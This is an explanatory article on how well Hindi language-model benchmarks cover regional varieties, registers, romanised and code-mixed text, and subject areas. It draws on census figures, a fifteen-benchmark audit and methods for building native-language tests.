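# Benchmarks for language models in Hindi and other low-resource languages: coverage of dialects and registers

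## What counts as Hindi, and what a benchmark score measures

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to answer questions, translate and write. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Developers and buyers use the scores to judge which model will serve speakers of a given language. Benchmarks for Hindi, the most widely spoken language of India, mostly contain standard written Hindi, often translated from English.

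Besides the standard language, the name "Hindi" covers dozens of regional forms, some of which many linguists regard as separate languages, and an everyday spoken language that Urdu speakers share. Many people also mix Hindi with English and type it in Latin letters. How well a "Hindi" score predicts a model's performance on a question in Bhojpuri, or on a chat message, depends on what the test includes.

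### From answers to a score

Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026), in *INDIC-DIALECT*, use a simple format to test regional forms of Hindi and of Odia, a language of eastern India. Each question, or item, gives the model one sentence in a regional form and four sentences in the standard language. One of the four is the correct translation and the other three come close to it. The model picks one. A right choice earns 1, a wrong choice earns 0, and the score is the mean:

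score = right answers ÷ number of items

A model that gets 62 of 100 items right scores 62%, compared with a baseline of about 25% for blind guessing.

People use the 62% score from translating those 100 sentences to estimate how the model would do on other sentences of the same kind and, more loosely, how well it "knows" the language. Statistics supports the first estimate. If the 100 items are a random draw from a large stock, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 0.049. The score on the whole stock then probably lies between 52% and 72%. With 10,000 items, the margin shrinks to about one point either way.

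The formula does not support the second step, because it does not account for what the benchmark's makers left out. Testing a model on more items from the same stock does not show how well it handles a different regional form or subject area (the topic of a question, such as law, health or farming).

It also matters where the items came from. In a native benchmark, people first wrote the items in the language under test, while in a translated benchmark they wrote them in another language, usually English, and then translated them. The same set can be native for one language and translated for others. For *INDIC-DIALECT*, experts wrote 1,000 sentences in Hindi, and native speakers then translated them into each regional form.

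### The varieties under one name

A variety is any form of a language that speakers distinguish, whether by region, formality, script or mixing with other languages. A dialect is a variety tied to a region or community, and people often dispute whether a dialect is a separate language.

Standard Hindi is based on Khari Boli, the speech of Delhi and western Uttar Pradesh. Awadhi is spoken to the east, in central Uttar Pradesh, and Bhojpuri farther east and into western Bihar. Magahi is spoken around Patna in Bihar, Maithili in the north of that state, and Chhattisgarhi in central India. Haryanvi and the Rajasthani group are spoken to the west, and Garhwali, Kumauni and Kangri in the Himalayan foothills. Many scholars now treat Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili as separate languages, on a different branch of the Indo-Aryan family from Khari Boli.

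Sharma and colleagues print one sentence in several of these regional forms and give them all the same English translation, "My teacher explained how cosmic rays are formed."

| Variety | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard Hindi | mērē śikṣaka nē batāyā ki brahmāṁḍīya kiraṇēṁ kaisē banatī haiṁ |
| Kulluvi (Himachal Pradesh) | mhārē śikṣaka dasu ki brahmāṁḍīya kiraṇēṁ kēnḍē banu sā |
| Mandyali (Himachal Pradesh) | mērī śikṣakē dasayā ki brahmāḍīya kiraṇā kiyāṁ banāṁ ī |
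| Bhatnair (Uttar Pradesh) | mērē mausṭara nai batāyau ki brahmāṁḍīya kiraṇē kaisai banai hai |
| Muzaffarnagar (Uttar Pradesh) | mērē māsṭara nē batāyō ki brahmāṁḍa kī kiraṇa kisa taraha sa banā saiṁ |

"Explained" is *batāyā* in standard Hindi and *dasu* in Kulluvi. "How" changes from *kaisē* to *kēnḍē* or *kiyāṁ*, and the final verb, "are formed", has a different ending in every row. The two Uttar Pradesh versions replace the Sanskrit word for teacher, *śikṣaka*, with a form of the English "master". The version from Meerut, in the Khari Boli region, is identical to standard Hindi.

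All of these are translations of a bookish Hindi sentence, and most of them keep its learned word for "cosmic" almost unchanged. An everyday sentence, such as one about a sick cow, would probably show larger differences between the varieties.

Hindi also varies by register, the variety speakers use in a particular situation, such as official, literary, polite or casual language. Official Hindi draws its vocabulary from Sanskrit, while everyday speech, which linguists often call Hindustani, has many Persian and Arabic words. A book is a *pustak* in official Hindi and usually a *kitāb* in everyday speech. Banerjee and Varshney (2026) argue in *A Pāṇinian Foundation for Indic Language Processing* that everyday Hindi and Urdu are close to being dialects of one language. Formal Urdu takes its learned words from Persian and Arabic, and at that level, they write, Hindi and Urdu speakers can no longer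 understand each other, although the grammar stays the same down to small words such as the possessive *kī*.

The two standards also use different scripts, Devanagari for Hindi and a form of the Perso-Arabic script for Urdu. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters instead. This romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, so the word for "not" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nai*. Code-mixing means using two languages within one sentence or conversation, and the Hindi–English kind is called Hinglish. "Meeting cancel ho gayi" ("the meeting got cancelled") uses two English words in a Hindi sentence. Banerjee and Varshney say such mixing is especially pronounced on social media and in urban speech.

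These differences combine in one person's writing. A Bhojpuri speaker can write to a cousin in Latin letters with English nouns, and to a government office in Sanskritised Hindi.

### Counting the speakers

The latest official figures come from the 2011 census, whose language results the Office of the Registrar General, India published in *Language* (2018). Enumerators asked for each person's mother tongue, defined as the language the person's mother spoke to them in childhood. They were instructed to record whatever name they heard, without judging whether it was a dialect of another language.

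This produced 19,569 different names. The office's staff reduced them to 1,369 mother tongues, set aside another 1,474 names as unclassifiable, and sorted the mother tongues into 121 languages. Respondents chose the names, and the office chose the groups. Its *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues* lists more than fifty named mother tongues under Hindi, including these:

| Mother tongue | Speakers in 2011 | Language group in the census |
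|---|---|---|
| Hindi, under that name | 322,230,097 | Hindi |
| Bhojpuri | 50,579,447 | Hindi |
| Rajasthani | 25,806,344 | Hindi |
| Chhattisgarhi | 16,245,190 | Hindi |
| Magahi | 12,706,825 | Hindi |
| Haryanvi | 9,806,519 | Hindi |
| Awadhi | 3,850,906 | Hindi |
| Khari Boli | 50,195 | Hindi |
| **Whole Hindi group** | **528,347,193** | |
| Maithili | 13,353,347 | Maithili |
| Urdu | 50,725,762 | Urdu |

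The whole group makes up 43.6% of India's population, including the 26.6% who answered "Hindi". The figure for Khari Boli is tiny, presumably because its speakers call their language Hindi.

In individual states the gap can be much wider. According to The India Forum's *India's Linguistic Diversity* (2022), Hindi is the language of 85.9% of people in Himachal Pradesh in the grouped count, but the mother tongue of 15.7%, behind both Pahari and Kangri. The same article measures diversity with Greenberg's index, the chance that two people picked at random have different languages, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. With the census groups, Himachal Pradesh scores 1 − (0.859² + 0.090² + …), or about 0.25, where 0.090 is Punjabi's share. With mother tongues, it scores 0.83. The Hindu reports that in Haryana, 42% of the people in the Hindi group named Haryanvi as their mother tongue.

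The census groupings can change, as Maithili shows. In the censuses from 1971 to 1991, the office counted it under Hindi. A constitutional amendment then added Maithili to the Eighth Schedule, the constitution's list of languages that the state undertakes to promote, and the office has counted it separately since the 2001 results. The number of Maithili speakers rose by 3% between 1981 and 1991, then by 57% between 1991 and 2001. India's population grew by about a fifth in that second decade, so births cannot explain the jump. Probably more people gave Maithili as their answer, or the office counted more of their answers as Maithili.

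The usual linguistic test, whether speakers understand each other, would produce yet another classification. According to The India Forum, Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi should have been one language by that test, and Rajasthani and Kumauni separate ones. Researchers and the census office also classify some varieties differently. For example, Sharma and colleagues include Bilaspuri, from Himachal Pradesh, among their dialects of Hindi, while the office counts it under Punjabi.

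Many North Indians distinguish a *bhasha*, a proper language, from a *boli*, a way of speaking, and may list Hindi as their language on official forms even if they speak Bhojpuri at home. The figure for Bhojpuri is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

People still dispute what counts as Hindi. In October 2026, a delegation from a national Marwari association asked the law minister to add Rajasthani to the Eighth Schedule, the Hindi news outlet PressNote (2026) reported. New figures will have to wait for the next census, whose main door-to-door count runs from 25 January to 28 February 2027 (Ranjan, *Census 2027*, 2026). It will record each person's mother tongue and other languages known (The Pioneer, *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste*, 2026). The data on other languages should help show how many people use standard Hindi alongside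 something else.

### Why a language of this size is low-resource

Researchers call a language low-resource when they have little text to train models on and few tests to check them with, however many people speak it. According to The India Forum, Bhojpuri has about as many speakers in India as Spanish has in Spain, but schools and offices across the Hindi-speaking states use Hindi. Bhojpuri speakers do much of their formal writing in another variety, and models are trained mainly on written text. Sharma and colleagues find that the regional dialects of Hindi and Odia are almost absent from the web.

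Classifications that rank languages by available data usually put Hindi well above most other Indian languages, which is fair for Standard Hindi. Kumar, Raj and Saha (2026), in *BhashaSutra*, surveyed more than 200 datasets for Indian languages and found that most work goes to a few relatively well-supported languages. The survey includes Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili, for instance in a dataset for identifying names of people and places, but such a dataset doesn't test whether a model can answer a health question in Magahi. The survey's tallies also count studies and datasets without regard to size, and they group multilingual resources into one "Indic" category, which, as the three acknowledge, can hide how uneven the coverage is.

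"Low-resource" therefore describes most of the varieties under the name Hindi, along with many combinations of variety and subject area. It fits the written standard less well. The supply of text can change. Bihar plans to teach the first two school classes in Bhojpuri, Magahi, Maithili and three other regional languages, according to Jagran Josh's *Bihar Primary Schools to Teach in Regional Languages* (2026). Textbooks for those classes would add written material where little exists.

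### What a Hindi score holds for

A benchmark score applies to the kind of material its makers sampled, under the scoring rule they chose. The clearest Hindi evidence for this comes from speech recognition, which turns recordings into text, rather than from tests of written answers. For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,062 people in 102 districts describing pictures, and three people independently transcribed each clip. The three transcripts matched exactly for only 0.6% of the clips. Much of the disagreement was in punctuation and markup, but even without those, all three transcripts differed from one another for about three-quarters of the clips, because Hindi often allows more than one correct way to write what someone said.

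This affects the usual measure, word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. Across ten systems, the average error rate was 24.8% when the researchers accepted only one transcript as correct, and 17.8% when a word could match any of the three. The recordings and the systems' output were the same both times, so the difference of about seven points came from how many transcripts the researchers accepted.

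The ranking of the ten systems stayed the same as the researchers added transcripts, but it changed when they ran five of the systems on a second Hindi benchmark. The recordings in the two benchmarks come from largely different places, with only 12 districts in common. Geography may not be the only reason for the change, since the second benchmark also includes people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than unrehearsed speech. Whatever the cause, someone choosing among these systems would see a different ranking depending on which Hindi benchmark they used.

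Scores might still carry over between varieties. Banerjee and Varshney hold that dialects and registers typically differ in pronunciation and vocabulary but share an underlying grammar, in which case a model that handles standard Hindi already has most of what it needs for Awadhi. Sharma and colleagues disagree, and describe dialects with their own word endings and sentence patterns. The sample sentence supports them on word endings, though one sentence is thin evidence. Banerjee and Varshney concede that present models, which learn mostly from written standards, struggle with dialect, register and mixing. A shared grammar is a reason to hope for transfer, but only a test in the other variety can measure how much a particular model achieves.

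Even within the sampled variety, a score can mislead if the model's training data included test items, a problem called contamination. If the model recalls the answers, its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Small varieties may be more vulnerable to this than standard Hindi. When a dialect has almost no text online, a test set published there could make up a noticeable share of the next model's training data in that dialect.

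## Checking which varieties and domains existing benchmarks cover

People who choose a model for Hindi speakers usually start from published scores, but two Hindi benchmarks can rank the same systems differently. An audit helps them decide which scores to rely on by comparing the test items with what their users will ask of a model. It requires only the papers and data files that benchmark makers publish.

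### How to audit a test suite

Sitaram, in *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, a talk from Microsoft Research India, describes a chatbot for cataract surgery patients in Bengaluru. One of the questions it received was "Agar operation ke baad pain ho raha hai, to kya karna hai?" ("If there is pain after the operation, what should I do?"). The writer typed Hindi in Latin letters, used two English words and wanted advice in free text. A developer planning a similar service for northern India could find out in four steps whether any benchmark contains questions of this kind:

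1. List the varieties, subject areas and tasks that the intended users need.
2. Make a table with one cell for each combination of variety, subject area and task. The cataract question belongs in the cell "romanised Hinglish, health, open question".
3. For each benchmark, record who wrote the items, in which variety and script, from what source, how many fall in each cell, and under what licence.
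4. Mark the cells that no benchmark fills, and those with too few items to give a usable score.

Real questions are the best guide for the first step. Sitaram and colleagues began the Samiksha benchmark project by interviewing civil society organisations that work in health, two of which shared samples of their chatbot logs. The team sorted what it learned into 15 themes and eight genres of health topics. It collected one question in Hindi that a person translating English exam questions would be unlikely to think of. The question came from someone whose older relatives said to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth, while the hospital's doctors prevented it.

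A grid of six varieties, five subject areas and four tasks has 120 cells, but few services need them all. A hospital in Patna, for example, can leave out tax law and literary Hindi and concentrate on the cells that match its patients' questions.

The third step takes the most work, because one benchmark often mixes items of different origins. For *MILU*, Verma, Khan and colleagues (2024) collected multiple-choice questions from Indian competitive exams in 11 languages. Where a subject had fewer than 100 questions in some language, they used a model to translate more from English. These translations make up only 115 of the 14,837 Hindi questions but 3,411 of the 4,099 Punjabi ones, so MILU is almost entirely a native benchmark for Hindi and mostly a translated one for Punjabi.

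*Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (Kamath, Singla and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of five Hindi datasets, each built by a different method. Annotators wrote 848 instruction-following prompts in Hindi from scratch. They also checked a machine translation of 1,319 school maths problems and flagged about 10% of it as inaccurate. Nobody checked the machine translation of 2,251 function-calling items, which test whether a model can turn a request into a command for other software. The largest dataset has 5,948 questions about documents, and the paper gives the share that people checked as 5% in one place and about 10% in another. Fewer than a tenth of the suite's 10,566 items were originally written in Hindi.

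Cleaning a dataset can also remove varieties unintentionally. Verma and colleagues used a language detector and a character-set filter to discard questions in the wrong language. A filter that expects Devanagari would also discard any Hindi question written in Latin letters. Exam papers probably contain few such questions, but the same filter would delete much of what people write in chat messages.

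An auditor counting a benchmark's items should count distinct questions. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has 2,100 items in romanised Hindi mixed with English, made from 700 questions, 100 for each of seven tasks, rewritten at three levels of mixing. Three versions of one question carry less information than three separate questions, so the score for a single task is based on about 100 questions. By the standard error formula, the score's margin of error can be as wide as ten points either way. A hundred questions are enough to show that a model fails badly at a task, but often too few to tell which of two good models is better.

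Finally, the auditor should consult the makers' own description of each dataset, because summaries can be wrong. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) has a useful comparison of nine multilingual benchmarks, but it lists MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of an English set of exam questions into 14 other languages, as machine-translated. OpenAI says professional human translators did the work.

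### The audit for Hindi

Three of the multilingual benchmarks developers use most derive from MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They are MMMLU; *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which covers 42 languages; and *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 29 languages and is based on a harder successor to MMLU. Romanou and colleagues classify the knowledge in all three as centred on the United States. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) reports that annotators labelled which Global MMLU questions depend on cultural knowledge, so users can at least score those separately.

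Meta's No Language Left Behind team built FLORES-200, a translation test, from English Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage articles. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) then wrote reading-comprehension questions about the same passages for *The Belebele Benchmark*. INCLUDE and its successor, INCLUDE-2.0, instead use exam questions from each region, while *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) uses questions written separately for each language on locally relevant topics.

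*Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) introduced IndicXTREME, which tests understanding of Indian languages through nine tasks. *IndicGenBench* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can produce translations, summaries and short answers in 29 languages. OpenAI's IndQA (2025) consists of open-ended questions on Indian culture and everyday life. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) warns against treating IndicXTREME, IndicGenBench and MILU as interchangeable measures of model quality, since they test different abilities.

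Each row of the table covers one benchmark. "Standard" means standard Hindi in Devanagari. The table includes Maithili because many people still class it with Hindi, although the census now counts it separately.

| Benchmark and source | Hindi and related varieties | Origin of the items | Items per variety | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU, Singh and colleagues | Standard | English exam questions; human and machine translation | 14,042 | Multiple choice, academic subjects |
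| MMMLU, OpenAI | Standard | The same questions; human translation | 14,042 | Multiple choice, academic subjects |
| MMLU-ProX, Xuan and colleagues | Standard | Harder English questions; human and machine translation | 11,829 | Multiple choice, academic subjects |
| Belebele, Bandarkar and colleagues | Standard; romanised | English questions on FLORES passages; human translation | 900 | Reading comprehension |
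| FLORES-200, Meta | Standard, Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi, Magahi, Maithili | English web articles; human translation | 2,009 public sentences | Translation |
| INCLUDE, Romanou and colleagues | Standard | Local exams | About 550 | Multiple choice, academic and regional subjects |
| INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues | Standard; Maithili | Local exams | 4,804; 245 | Multiple choice, academic and regional subjects |
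| MultiLoKo, Hupkes and Bogoychev | Standard | New questions on local topics | 500 | Factual questions |
| IndicXTREME, *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* | Standard; Maithili in some tasks | Older datasets and new ones by language experts | Varies by task | Classification, tagging, question answering, retrieval |
| IndicGenBench, Singh and colleagues | Standard, Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi, Garhwali, Haryanvi, Maithili, Malvi, Marwari, Rajasthani | Existing test sets; mostly human translation from English | 500 summaries, 1,012 sentences, 539 questions; 1,190 more questions in standard Hindi | Summarising, translation, short answers |
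| MILU, Verma and colleagues | Standard | Indian exams | 14,837 | Multiple choice, 41 subjects |
| IndQA, OpenAI | Standard; Hinglish | New questions by Indian experts | 2,278 across 12 languages | Open questions on culture and daily life |
| Five-part Hindi suite, Kamath and colleagues | Standard | Mostly machine translation, partly checked | 10,566 | Instructions, conversation, maths, documents, function calls |
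| INDIC-DIALECT, Sharma and colleagues | Standard, Bhatnair, Bilaspuri, Kulluvi, Mandyali, Meerut, Muzaffarnagar, Sirmouri | New Hindi sentences; human translation into dialects | About 1,000 | Naming the dialect, translation |
| Indi-RomCoM, Das and colleagues | Romanised, mixed with English | Existing test sets; automatic mixing and romanising | 2,100, from 700 questions | Seven tasks, including maths, sentiment and toxicity |

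The table leaves out licences because the papers often do not state them. In their survey of Indian-language resources, discussed below, Kumar and colleagues place MILU in a group whose licence terms are often undocumented or unclear. Anyone who wants to reuse items, especially in a commercial product, should check the terms on each dataset's download page.

Three of the fifteen benchmarks include romanised or mixed Hindi: Belebele, IndQA and Indi-RomCoM. For Belebele, annotators used transliteration software to help convert the Hindi passages into Latin letters. The passages are still careful translations of English articles, so the test measures whether a model can read the script more than whether it understands chat. For Indi-RomCoM, software produced the mixing and the spelling, and bilingual annotators rated how natural samples looked. Neither Belebele nor Indi-RomCoM contains messages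 that people typed for their own purposes.

No benchmark in the table therefore covers the cataract question. IndQA comes closest, with open questions in Hinglish, but health is not one of its ten subject areas. Sitaram reports a better match outside the table, a comparison of 24 models on real questions to the cataract chatbot in Indian English and four Indian languages. Other developers of health services could run similar comparisons with their own logs, if patients' privacy allows it.

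Benchmarks cover more regional varieties than the usual leaderboards suggest, but test only a few tasks in each, across the Hindi belt, the states of northern and central India where Hindi is the main official language. With IndicGenBench, a developer can test a model in Bhojpuri on translating sentences, summarising news and giving short factual answers. In the factual task, the question is in Bhojpuri but the passage containing the answer is in English. IndicGenBench's other question-answering task, which uses the same language for the passage and question, leaves out every regional variety of Hindi.

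Researchers could fill part of that gap with little extra work. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that FLORES-200 contains passages in 83 languages that Belebele does not include, and that researchers can pair those passages with Belebele questions in another language. Bhojpuri, Awadhi and Magahi are among the 83. This would test whether a model understands a written passage in Magahi, which no benchmark in the table currently does, but not whether it can answer in Magahi.

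The Hindi dialects in INDIC-DIALECT come from Himachal Pradesh and western Uttar Pradesh, and none of them appears in IndicGenBench. Together the two benchmarks cover more regions, but a reader cannot check a model's score in a Hindi dialect on one against its score in the same dialect on the other. Despite its general name, INDIC-DIALECT lacks Bhojpuri, Magahi, Awadhi and Chhattisgarhi.

The largest gap is the lack of questions first written in Bhojpuri, Rajasthani, Chhattisgarhi, Magahi, Haryanvi or Awadhi. About 119 million people named one of these six as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, but none of the fifteen benchmarks contains such a question. Singh and colleagues, who used translation to build IndicGenBench, give practical reasons for doing so. Parallel items make scores comparable across languages, and many small languages have no clean body of text, such as a Wikipedia,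 from which to write questions. Those are good reasons to start with translation, but they leave open how models handle the questions that speakers of these varieties would choose to ask.

Maithili is the exception, with 245 exam questions in INCLUDE-2.0. Romanou and colleagues found that its ranking of models was among the five, out of 91 languages, that agreed least with the overall ranking. Chance probably explains some of this, since a model's score on 245 questions has a margin of error of up to about six points either way. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the best model overall is also the best for Maithili.

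**Subject areas and tasks.** Existing benchmarks cover exam-style knowledge in standard Hindi well. MILU alone has questions on subjects from engineering to festivals, including health and law. But an auditor who recorded only the subject area would overestimate this coverage. MILU's health questions are multiple-choice and cover topics such as public health policy, modern healthcare and Ayurvedic medicine. They do not test whether a model gives safe advice about pain after an operation. Similarly, a MILU question about how much money a government scheme pays small farmers is of little help in judging a model's advice on a diseased crop.

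Outside standard Hindi, most benchmark material comes from news, encyclopaedia and travel articles, or from the general-knowledge sentences in INDIC-DIALECT. For every regional variety, the benchmarks contain little or no material on health advice, farming or dealings with government offices.

Samiksha could fill some of these cells. Sitaram describes plans for about 20,000 items in 11 languages, covering health, education, finance, law, agriculture and culture. The pilot had collected about 800 questions in three languages. The planned languages include Hindi but none of the regional varieties, so whether Samiksha helps Bhojpuri speakers will depend on how the project treats text that they write and call Hindi.

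Register is the hardest part of the table to fill in, because benchmark makers rarely record it. Bandarkar and colleagues aimed to keep formality the same across languages, and Sharma and colleagues told their dialect translators to preserve register. These measures help keep comparisons fair, but they don't provide separate scores for, say, official and casual Hindi, so an auditor would have to sample the items and label them by hand.

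### What the BhashaSutra survey adds

An audit of fifteen well-known benchmarks can miss smaller ones. The widest inventory is BhashaSutra, a survey by Kumar and colleagues. It covers datasets as well as more than 50 benchmarks and 100 models and tools, grouped into 17 tasks.

They searched the proceedings of the main language-technology and speech conferences, preprint servers, and the collections of Indian institutions such as AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. They used search terms such as "Hindi dataset" and "code-mixed corpus", then followed citations backwards and forwards from influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts, they read the full texts, removed duplicates and compared the result with earlier surveys. None of their example search terms names a dialect, so anyone auditing the Hindi belt should also search for names such as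 "Bhojpuri" and "Magahi", including alternative spellings.

The survey groups multilingual resources under "Indic", so its count for Hindi includes only those that cover Hindi alone. Of the fifteen benchmarks in the table, only the five-part Hindi suite would qualify. IndicGenBench, probably the most useful single test for Bhojpuri, would not count toward Bhojpuri's total. The counts are a reasonable measure of how much research focuses on a single language, but a poor measure of which tests exist for that language.

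Kumar and colleagues decided not to rank resources by quality, because standards differ between tasks, so a carefully checked test and an unchecked machine translation each count as one resource. They chose works to represent the range of the field rather than list every one, so a dataset's absence from the survey is only weak evidence that it does not exist.

With those limits, Kumar and colleagues' account of the gaps largely agrees with the table. The few well-supported languages include Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. Social media posts dominate the data on sentiment, hate speech and misinformation, while news and legal texts dominate summarisation. Kumar and colleagues also find that too little work on basic tasks, including translation and question answering, addresses code-mixing, romanised text and variable spelling. In their view, code-mixed datasets should cover summarisation,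 question answering and dialogue as well as sentiment and hate speech.

### How the label "Hindi" hides a gap

Most users see only a language label, not a table of cells. The label often appears in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. "Supports Hindi" may mean that the training data included Hindi, that the developer tested the model in Hindi, or that the model met some standard in Hindi. A reader who knows that the census counted 528 million speakers in the Hindi group could easily conclude that the model serves all of them.

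Researchers rely on such labels too. *HinTel-AlignBench* (Chigrupaatii, Kanishka and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images in Hindi and Telugu, and included a model only if its developer claimed that it could handle the language. This sensibly avoided blaming models for languages they were never meant to handle. Even so, accuracy fell by an average of 8.3 points when the same questions were in Hindi instead of English, and by 3.8 points for GPT-4.1. The Hindi questions were in standard Hindi, the variety for which a claim of support is most likely to hold.

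Language codes cause a similar problem. Many datasets mark every Hindi item "hi" or "hin", whatever its script or register, and a Bhojpuri or Awadhi sentence may get the same code if nobody identified it. Once developers average the scores under one code, readers cannot recover the separate results. FLORES-200 and Belebele use codes that combine language and script. Both include *hin_Deva* for Hindi in Devanagari, and Belebele also includes *hin_Latn* for Hindi in Latin letters, so a model can have a separate score for each. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* likewise reports coverage of languages and scripts separately. Script codes separate out romanised text, but they don't show whether a text is a government notice or a chat between friends.

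In 2025, the Hindi results that major developers published came largely from MMMLU. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists a separate Hindi score, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude gave the Hindi score as a percentage of the English one. These results are more informative than a bare claim of support, and MMMLU has the advantage of human translation. In the audit, however, they fill only the cells for multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge in standard Hindi translated from English. A model could score 90% on MMMLU and still fail on Magahi or on the cataract question.

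Developers change their test suites between releases, so a buyer should look up every Hindi result in the current card and place it in the table. If a card reports only an average over many languages, the buyer should ask the developer for the Hindi score. A result on MILU or INCLUDE-2.0 would add coverage of Indian exam knowledge, and one on IndicGenBench would add coverage of several regional varieties if the developer publishes a score for each.

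## Building a test from material written in the language

Many cells in the audit are empty because nobody has written test questions in those varieties. Researchers can get questions originally written in the language by collecting past exam papers, asking experts to write new questions, or asking ordinary speakers what they would want to know. Exam papers supply by far the most questions, but in formal language. Experts and ordinary speakers produce fewer, but on subjects that exams rarely cover.

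### Collecting exam papers

With exams, the exam boards have already done the writing and usually supply the answers. Verma and colleagues built MILU in four steps:

1. They scraped more than 150,000 questions from websites that publish past papers for national and state exams.
2. They removed duplicates, questions with pictures or reading passages, and questions with more than four options, then checked a sample in each language by hand.
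3. They sorted the questions by subject. Only about 45% had an accurate topic label, so they machine-translated the rest into English and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, assign topics. They merged the resulting 20,000 or so overlapping labels into 41 subjects.
4. They kept at most 500 questions per subject in each language, about 80,000 in all.

State exams supply much of the local material, such as regional history, festivals and government schemes. Even technical questions can have Indian subjects, such as what kind of waves FASTag, India's electronic road toll system, uses. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested in 2024, scored 78.6% on the Hindi questions. Five of the six models that developers had adapted specifically for Hindi scored between 25% and 32%, where guessing would score 25%. Models have improved a great deal since, but those results are a reason not to assume that a model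 made for Hindi is good at it.

Many exam papers exist only as PDF files, and extracting questions from them can introduce errors. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) describes using text-recognition software on such papers and then a language model to find where each question began and match it to the answer key. A mistake at either stage can attach a wrong answer to a good question, so experts checked the extracted pairs. If 3% of the answers in a test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 97%, and small differences between strong models mean little.

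For INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues worked with native speakers and regional associations, who supplied school, university, professional and licensing exams. Native speakers compared the extracted questions with the original documents and corrected them. Contributors of new material could choose between payment and co-authorship of the paper. The basic rate rose from $0.50 to $0.70 per question with the size of the contribution, with a bonus of $0.05 for papers that needed manual work and a further 5% or 10% for covering more subjects. Someone who delivered 1,000 such questions on three subjects would earn:

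1,000 × ($0.65 + $0.05) × 1.10 = $770

A research group could afford a Magahi or Bhojpuri test at that price if suitable exams existed. Verma and colleagues limited MILU to 11 languages because they could not readily find questions in smaller ones. INCLUDE-2.0 leaves out Bhojpuri and Magahi but covers Maithili, the only one of the three with constitutional recognition.

Contamination is harder to fix. Companies that collect training data can scrape the same websites as benchmark makers, so a model may have been trained on an exam question and its answer before they entered a benchmark. About 78% of INCLUDE-2.0 is newly collected, unpublished material, which reduces the risk, but its public release creates the same risk for future models, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge.

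### Four kinds of regional knowledge

INCLUDE-2.0 has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The questions from India cover 14 languages very unevenly, with 11,237 in Telugu but only 111 in Urdu.

The original INCLUDE covered 44 languages. The new version labels each question by how the answer depends on a place:

| Kind of knowledge | Meaning | Indian example |
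|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | Shyam earns 12,000 rupees a month and saves 1,200. What percentage does he save? |
| Region-conditional | The same question has different answers in different places | At what age can a citizen vote? |
| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place, well documented internationally | In which year did India become independent? |
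| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place, recorded mainly in local sources | Which decision by the Maharashtra government on 24 November 2001 had a far-reaching effect on education? |

The questions about Shyam and Maharashtra are adapted from MILU, and the other two are simple illustrations. The label depends on the knowledge a person needs to answer, so a question with Indian names can still be region-agnostic. MILU includes a question about the type of sound vibrations a sitar produces, which Verma and colleagues highlight as India-centred. Under the INCLUDE-2.0 rules, it would probably count as region-agnostic, because the physics of a plucked string is the same everywhere.

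GPT-5.5 assigned the labels. To check them, two AI specialists independently labelled 100 questions, 25 of each kind, without seeing the model's choices. On average, the model agreed with each person on 79.5% of the questions. With four equally common labels, random labelling would produce about 25% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.795 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.73

The two specialists agreed with each other slightly less often, on 76% of the questions (κ = 0.68). The paper's main text reports this figure as the agreement between people and the model, but the appendix shows that it is the agreement between the two specialists. When the specialists agreed, the model gave the same label about nine times in ten.

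That is good agreement for a difficult judgement, but the check provides little evidence about Hindi. The sample contained at most four questions in any one language, and the specialists read them in English translation. A scholar from Bihar would be better able to judge whether a fact about a Maithili wedding song is well documented outside the region.

### Weak language or missing knowledge

Romanou and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to translate every question and its answer options into English. If a model gets a Maithili question about a local festival wrong but answers the English version correctly, it has learned the fact, and the problem is more likely its weak Maithili. If it gets both versions wrong, it probably hasn't learned the fact. A model might also answer correctly only in Maithili, either because it recalls the fact more easily in that language or because the translation distorted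 the question.

Region-agnostic questions serve as a control, because a model that fails on them in another language isn't missing any local facts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, shows how the comparison works. Of the regional questions it answered correctly in English, it missed 57.5% in the original language. Of the region-agnostic questions it answered correctly in English, it missed 54.2%. The difference is what remains after allowing for general trouble with the language:

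57.5 − 54.2 = 3.3 percentage points

This difference was at most 5.8 points across all 24 model configurations. So when a model could answer a regional question in English but not in the original language, general difficulty with the language was usually the larger cause. Larger open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were more accurate overall, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the gap between English and other languages narrowed with size.

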